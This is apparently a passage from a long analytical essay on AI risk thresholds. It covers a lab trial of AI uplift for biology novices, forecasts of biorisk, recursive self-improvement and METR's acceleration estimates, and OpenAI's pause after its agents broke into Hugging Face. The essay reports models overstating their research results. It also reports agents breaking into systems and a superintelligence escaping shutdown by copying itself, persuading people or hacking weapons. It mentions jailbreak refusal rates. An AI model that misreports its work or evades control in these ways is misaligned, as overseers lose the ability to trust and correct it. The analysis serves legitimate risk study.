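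*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether reaching a biology threshold means real danger. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The AI group had Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

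For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no biology instruction or protocols, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for. The tasks used harmless materials and stood in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

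The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The table shows this result and the results for the separate tasks. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

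| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
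| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

All the intervals include 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and other results point the same way. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. If the five tasks are independent, though, at least one result that strong would turn up by luck about 12% of the time. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step.

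Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. The models most likely helped a little, but they may have made no difference, and they almost certainly helped less than they had on computer tasks.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It was better able to rule out a large effect. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the interval for the difference, from −9.9 to +6.9, excludes the ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario. The tasks were also easier than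 real ones, since participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages together.

However, the trial's participants had at most 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2025 definition of the lower level assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. A trial of this length can't rule out that Opus 4 would have made a large difference to someone who worked for longer.

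### Why the models helped so little

Participants in the AI group used it regularly, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But those who used it more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. By the end of the trial, the group found the AI less helpful than they had in the second week. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a flask or what dying cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

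Cloning went badly for a different reason. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert would probably have noticed the mistakes. A novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one and may not know what to ask next, so a benchmark whose questions come from experts will tend to overstate what novices can get from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for the same reason, people with some university biology may gain more than novices.

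The novices' inexperience may be a bigger obstacle than the model's limitations. The models available to the AI group included o4-mini, and a version of it wrote robot scripts that assembled DNA correctly for Liu and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues used different tasks and supplied both the robot and the expertise to set it up. But it suggests that a trial of untrained people asking questions in a chat window is weak evidence of what a similar model could do if it controlled laboratory equipment.

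### What the forecasters expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

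The forecasters were therefore wrong about capability by at least five years. The fivefold increase in risk is also somewhat doubtful. The study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports in its summary that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet its median risk forecast is slightly lower than the one for the high score. Perhaps the experts took the high score as a sign of a very capable AI in general, or perhaps they were not distinguishing finely between frightening scenarios.

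The institute then surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
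| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast overall | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters in the two surveys underestimated how soon models would reach the test scores, which came much earlier than expected. They also overestimated the practical help from models that turned out to give little. Both errors could come from assuming that the scores and the practical help would arrive at about the same time.

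The second survey is also a rough check on the link to harm. Its respondents made their first forecasts after o3 had matched the virologists, so anyone who accepted the earlier estimate should have put the risk near 1.5%. Their median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. However, the two surveys had different panels, and developers had added safeguards by the time of the second. Experts in the first survey had expected safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders together to bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

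As with cyberattacks, the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks the annual risk of an epidemic is equally likely to be 1.5% or 0.3% should, after a year without one, lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 49.7%.

### Was the line too low, or are the results out of date?

One reading of the evidence is that developers set the lower threshold too low. The trial tests this almost directly, because Anthropic had declared Opus 4 to be at the threshold a month before Hong and colleagues gave it to their novices. The novices did not become capable virologists with its help. The 2025 alarm was probably premature for people with a few weeks to work.

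The threshold itself was not at fault, since a model that actually enabled novices to make biological weapons would be dangerous by anyone's standard. The alarm came early because the declarations were precautions, and people who cite them as proof of danger are misusing them.

The other reading is that newer models have overtaken the ones the trial measured. Higher test scores alone are weak support for this, because the models of mid-2025 already outscored virologists on written tests but helped their users little. The argument is stronger for cloning, where the models' mistakes held users back. Among people with AI, 18% succeeded at virus production, for which the organisers supplied the DNA. If better models had removed cloning as an obstacle and changed nothing else, up to 18% might have completed all three core tasks, nearly 12 percentage points more than in the group without AI. That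 would exceed Righetti's ten points, though on tasks easier than making influenza.

The direct evidence on 2026 models is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work, with help from either Reflection's Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because its sample was small and included a large outlier. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but is uncertain about this.

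The forecasters in the second survey expect little change. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models is that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. They have been wrong in both directions before, so a new trial would be much better evidence than their predictions. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, it would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as their trial had. It should also include people with some laboratory training and AI agents that can operate equipment, since the 2025 trial tested neither.

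## Does each advance in AI speed up the next?

The threshold for AI research marks a change in how AI improves, whereas those for hacking and biology mark abilities that somebody could misuse. Past the AI research threshold, AI would make better AI, which would do the same work faster. Capability could then pass all the other thresholds before anyone was ready for them.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's

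The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes the passage.

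The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ before long, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ before long. He added that each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

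The step to AI++ rests on the assumption that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, on some agreed scale, the 25th successor is about eleven times as intelligent as the original AI. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, far short of AI++.

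The assumption also leaves out how long each generation takes to build. Each might be 10% better than the last but take ten years. An explosion also requires each generation to be built quickly, and preferably faster than the last.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so they needed far more money and labour to keep up that pace.

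He also argues that an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still be limited by how long its experiments take and how many chips it has to run them on.

The main reply is that harder ideas slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. Expanding a human workforce takes hiring and training, but AI research effort grows whenever the software improves, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers or better ones.

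Thorstad's chip example supports his argument less than it seems to. Chips doubled in power between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years, while the effort required for each doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the research workforce, the doublings would have come faster each time. Chips don't do research, and AI software may follow a different pattern, but the example shows that diminishing returns alone can't settle whether each advance in AI speeds up the next.

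### A model of the feedback

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the supply of chips is fixed. Let software quality be the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power, and suppose that each doubling of it takes *k* times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *k*^*n*) / (1 − *k*)

months, or *n* × *T* if *k* is exactly 1. The table uses a first doubling of six months.

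| | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling alone | 2.5 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling alone | 0.8 months | 6 months | 45 months |
| First five doublings | 20 months | 30 months | 49 months |
| First ten doublings | 27 months | 5 years | Nearly 17 years |
| All doublings, without end | 30 months | Forever | Forever |

If *k* is below 1, each advance speeds up the next, but if it is above 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.58.

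If research gets harder, so that the next doubling takes *m* times as much effort as the last, but the extra AI labour from better software makes research go *s* times as fast, then *k* = *m*/*s*.

If research needed only labour, doubling the AI workforce would make *s* equal to 2. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the labour makes research only √2, or 1.41, times as fast, under a simple formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas. If no amount of labour can make up for a lack of experiments, *s* is 1. With *m* at 1.14, the figure for chips, *k* is 0.57 if research needs only labour, 0.81 if labour and experiments matter equally, and 1.14 if experiments are the only limit. The same diminishing returns are therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

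Better software also eases the shortage of chips, since more efficient training reduces the number of chips needed for an experiment of a given size. How much this helps is disputed, because some ideas can be shown to work only in the largest models a company can train, and those tests still use as many chips as before.

The 30-month result can't be literally true. The thirtieth doubling would take about seven hours, which is too short for a serious training run, and by then each calculation would have to achieve as much as a billion calculations did at the start. World population once followed a similar curve, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which it became infinite in 2026. The actual population is now a little over eight billion.

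So *k* must eventually rise above 1, and Thorstad is right that nobody can assume explosive growth will last. But a threshold argument doesn't depend on it lasting. Five doublings would make software 32 times as good. Even with *k* at 1.25, the first three doublings take less than two years and make it eight times as good, which may be enough to reach a dangerous level in some other field.

Estimates of *k* fall on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Their range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That corresponds to a *k* from 2.8 down to 0.6, with a middle value of about 0.9. They gave roughly a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would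 produce more than ten. Nobody has measured *k* directly, because AI doesn't yet do all the research at any company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has come closest to observing the feedback from inside. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

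METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI, and the result depends a good deal on how one analyses the index.

| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
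|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain.

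*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

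Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This leaves reasonably good public evidence of an acceleration, but only weak public evidence that AI caused it. METR's finding is somewhat more credible because its team had not expected a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

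### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* considers a modest case in which AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast. Overall progress becomes only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of better AI, along with more chips and more data.

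Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to work backwards from METR's figure. If 60% of progress used to come from better software and 40% from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total rate of progress (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2). If labour and experiments matter equally, that software speedup requires about 2.7², or roughly seven, times as much labour. Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine times.

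The labour needed then keeps growing, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company needs more and more labour just to hold its new pace, and it can't hire people that quickly. Cotra therefore estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the labour speed-up needed today is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had found in its review of the company's February risk report that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate.

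An estimate based on code output is lower. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's staff would be working if they were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half of their time, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. Other plausible formulas gave between 2.3 and 2.9. The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer code than people do and some of that code is barely useful. Under Cotra's steps, a 2.8-fold speed-up of the researchers makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

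Either researchers sped up a great deal between July and October, or AI helps with much more than code, or METR's estimate of doubled progress is too high. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Anthropic's index is built from benchmarks and shares their usual weakness, since developers may have targeted the tasks it contains. OpenAI has released a different kind of measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models (their error in predicting text) over several years, measured on the company's own code.

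METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of data and computing power used, would suggest a slowdown, so the result is hard to attribute to ordinary growth in spending. The result also comes from a second company.

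But it is not evidence of sevenfold progress. Nobody knows how much ability a given drop in loss represents, and loss can't keep falling forever because some text is impossible to predict. A model might also get better at predicting OpenAI's code because its training data had come to resemble that code.

The data don't show the cause either. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects AI's largest contribution to come later. If people found most of the improvements of 2026, the sharp fall suggests that there was still a lot of room for improvement, and therefore that *m* is low. A low *m* would make future feedback more likely, but the fall itself would not be an example of feedback.

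### Who has the ideas?

To do all the research, AI must invent new methods as well as carry out people's ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

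Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where agents worked on two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' authors rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with a large speed-up, but the work AI can't help with limits how large it can be. If choosing and judging ideas used to take a fifth of researchers' time, research would go only five times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires that the work AI can't help with took less than a tenth of the time. If Cotra's estimate is about right, either judgement was always a small part of the job, or the models inside Anthropic are better at it than the ones Epoch AI tested.

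The second possibility is plausible because both studies were small and neither tested the companies' unreleased models. It seems less likely that judgement was always a small part of the job. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof at almost no cost, but testing an idea about how to train AI requires experiments that cost money and often give ambiguous results.

### Have models reached the AI-research thresholds?

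Anthropic and OpenAI both declared in November 2026 that they had reached a threshold for AI research, though not the same one.

| Company | Threshold | Declared reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | No |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, and AI is plausibly a substantial part of the reason | Yes, on 10 November |
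| OpenAI | High: like giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Yes, on 17 November |
| OpenAI | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No |

The two rows for Anthropic are alternative ways to meet one threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for the doubling. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two baseline years of progress in a single year, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

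In the prospectus for its stock-market launch, Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

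Counting expectations makes sense because a benchmark registers faster progress only after the research behind it is over, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check these expectations, because the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

The exact date of the crossing means little, because an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3 can't determine on which day progress passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by 15 July. According to Zinner, the company's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed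 the line. Cotra thinks METR's later assessment shows that they have.

Still, the rule about pace covered a case that a rule about full automation would have missed. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do the whole job. By November Anthropic had declared such an acceleration, although its newest model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

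OpenAI's wording comes from its 2025 framework and may have changed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classifies GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for self-improvement, and describes Astra as the first model OpenAI has released at that level. The 2025 framework defines the High level by how much a model helps researchers, so a model could reach it while *k* was well above 1. The Critical level is closer to the explosion Good described.

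### Why the forecasters changed their minds

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

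METR's assessment was their largest reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
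|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

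The methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement between their dates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and at least two use its staff's reports of their own productivity. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24 times, and much of the reason for the change would disappear. The group warns that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

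The forecast does not depend on an explosion, however. The method based on research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration, and still gives 2027. Someone persuaded by Thorstad that explosive growth can't last would need a separate argument against that date.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

AI progress can speed up without each advance speeding up the next. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models. People invented these models, and progress sped up because the new method worked well. A tool that doubled researchers' productivity would also raise the pace once, after which the pace would stay constant.

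The difference is hard to detect at first. Suppose that software used to double every 12 months and that AI cuts the next doubling to six. In the first year, software doubles 2.3 times if *k* is 0.8, twice if *k* is 1, and 1.8 times if *k* is 1.25. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes all of these, so its finding is compatible both with progress that feeds on itself and with progress that is about to slow down. After two years the totals would be 7.2, 4 and 3.1 doublings, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the explosive version would be most of the way to its limit.

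Anthropic also differs from the model in that people still do part of the research and the company's supply of chips keeps growing, so some of its progress comes from outside the loop. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would have to find that the pace of progress kept rising after allowing for extra chips and staff.

Some evidence suggests that it does. Cotra's argument implies that AI must contribute more each month just to keep progress at double its earlier pace, because the remaining ideas are harder. A year at that pace would therefore mean that AI's contribution had been growing. One of the AI Futures Project's calculations assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If that is right, the effect is growing quickly, but two uncertain estimates six months apart are a weak basis for a trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration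 compounds, an extrapolation she calls "naive" leads to superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds is disputed.

AI will reach the other thresholds sooner even if the speedup does not compound. If the pace of progress doubles, a dangerous level of capability that would have taken four years to reach will take two, and hospitals, software makers and legislators will have half as long to prepare.

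## Would anyone stop before the threshold?

The continuation premise is that nobody will stop, slow or offset the process in time. Until 2026, the evidence on this was mostly promises and predictions. Since then a leading developer has paused some of its work, which makes the premise easier to test.

### The checkpoints argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a short answer to anyone who imagines an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off: "don't build one." The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues give a longer version. A superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and society would pass many milestones on the way there, with a chance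 to reconsider at each one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people who misuse it.)

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, combines these remarks into one argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster.

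This conclusion is about what people can do, but the continuation premise is about what they will do. For example, a smoker who is able to refuse each cigarette may still smoke for forty years.

The number of checkpoints also matters less than whether they fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints has an independent, even chance of stopping the process, it gets past all five only about 3% of the time. But if checkpoints fail only under intense competition, which has an even chance of occurring and makes all five fail together, the process gets past them half the time.

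Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also be so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage.

They are probably right about superintelligence, but largely because they define it as a system that far outdoes people in nearly every domain, which by definition makes it good at outwitting them. The reply is less convincing for weaker systems that people misuse. A developer can close a criminal's account or withdraw a model from its servers, so late checks keep working until somebody publishes or steals the weights.

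Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds the system. People must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate so that nobody does. Both are difficult. Some abilities are hard to predict, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to play down the risk. Their main evidence about cooperation is the response to an open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer joined. Because companies didn't stop when the money at stake was still limited, Swoboda and colleagues see no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest.

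That inference now needs revising, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI did stop some of its work, with far more money at stake.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI reports that it halted several kinds of work for different lengths of time after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

| What OpenAI halted | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared each kind of work separately |
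| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August until each kind of work met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

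Competition doesn't make stopping impossible. OpenAI announced a pause without its main rival, Anthropic. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

But the pause was short. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that makes no progress for two weeks ends up with a horizon about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have had. OpenAI restarted its largest run 38 days after it disclosed the July incident, and a complete stop of that length would have left its horizon about 21% shorter. The actual reduction was probably less, because smaller-scale training continued.

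The order of events is less encouraging than the pause itself. OpenAI first stopped training because of an accident, not a capability threshold. The possibility that Astra was Critical led it to halt further work only later, on 7 August. Learning from an accident is tolerable when the accident is a break-in with limited damage, but it would be a terrible way to learn about engineered viruses.

OpenAI also didn't stop before it had a dangerous model. Astra had its hacking abilities before the company had finished building the safeguards for them. OpenAI delayed the release, and it delayed the larger training runs for future versions even longer.

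OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The company therefore relied mostly on offsetting the danger, and the pause gave it time to do so.

It is harder to say whether the offset is large enough. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of those that sought help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. But OpenAI also runs filters and watches for suspicious use across conversations.

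Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September, soon after Astra's release, people were using the model so much that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. OpenAI had also faced pressure to pause. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Freedman thought more researchers would have followed if the company had not paused.

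### Would each slow down if the others did?

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research in case that ever became necessary, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

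Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. It may instead be an assurance game, which is easier to solve. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, where higher is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
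|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whether or not its rival does, so an agreement to slow down needs somebody to enforce it. In the assurance game, a developer prefers to slow down if it is confident that its rival will too, perhaps because racing is dangerous even for the winner. In that case, developers mainly need a way to check on one another.

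Statements by the companies' leaders fit the assurance game better. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown, and each has an interest in its rivals believing that it would cooperate.

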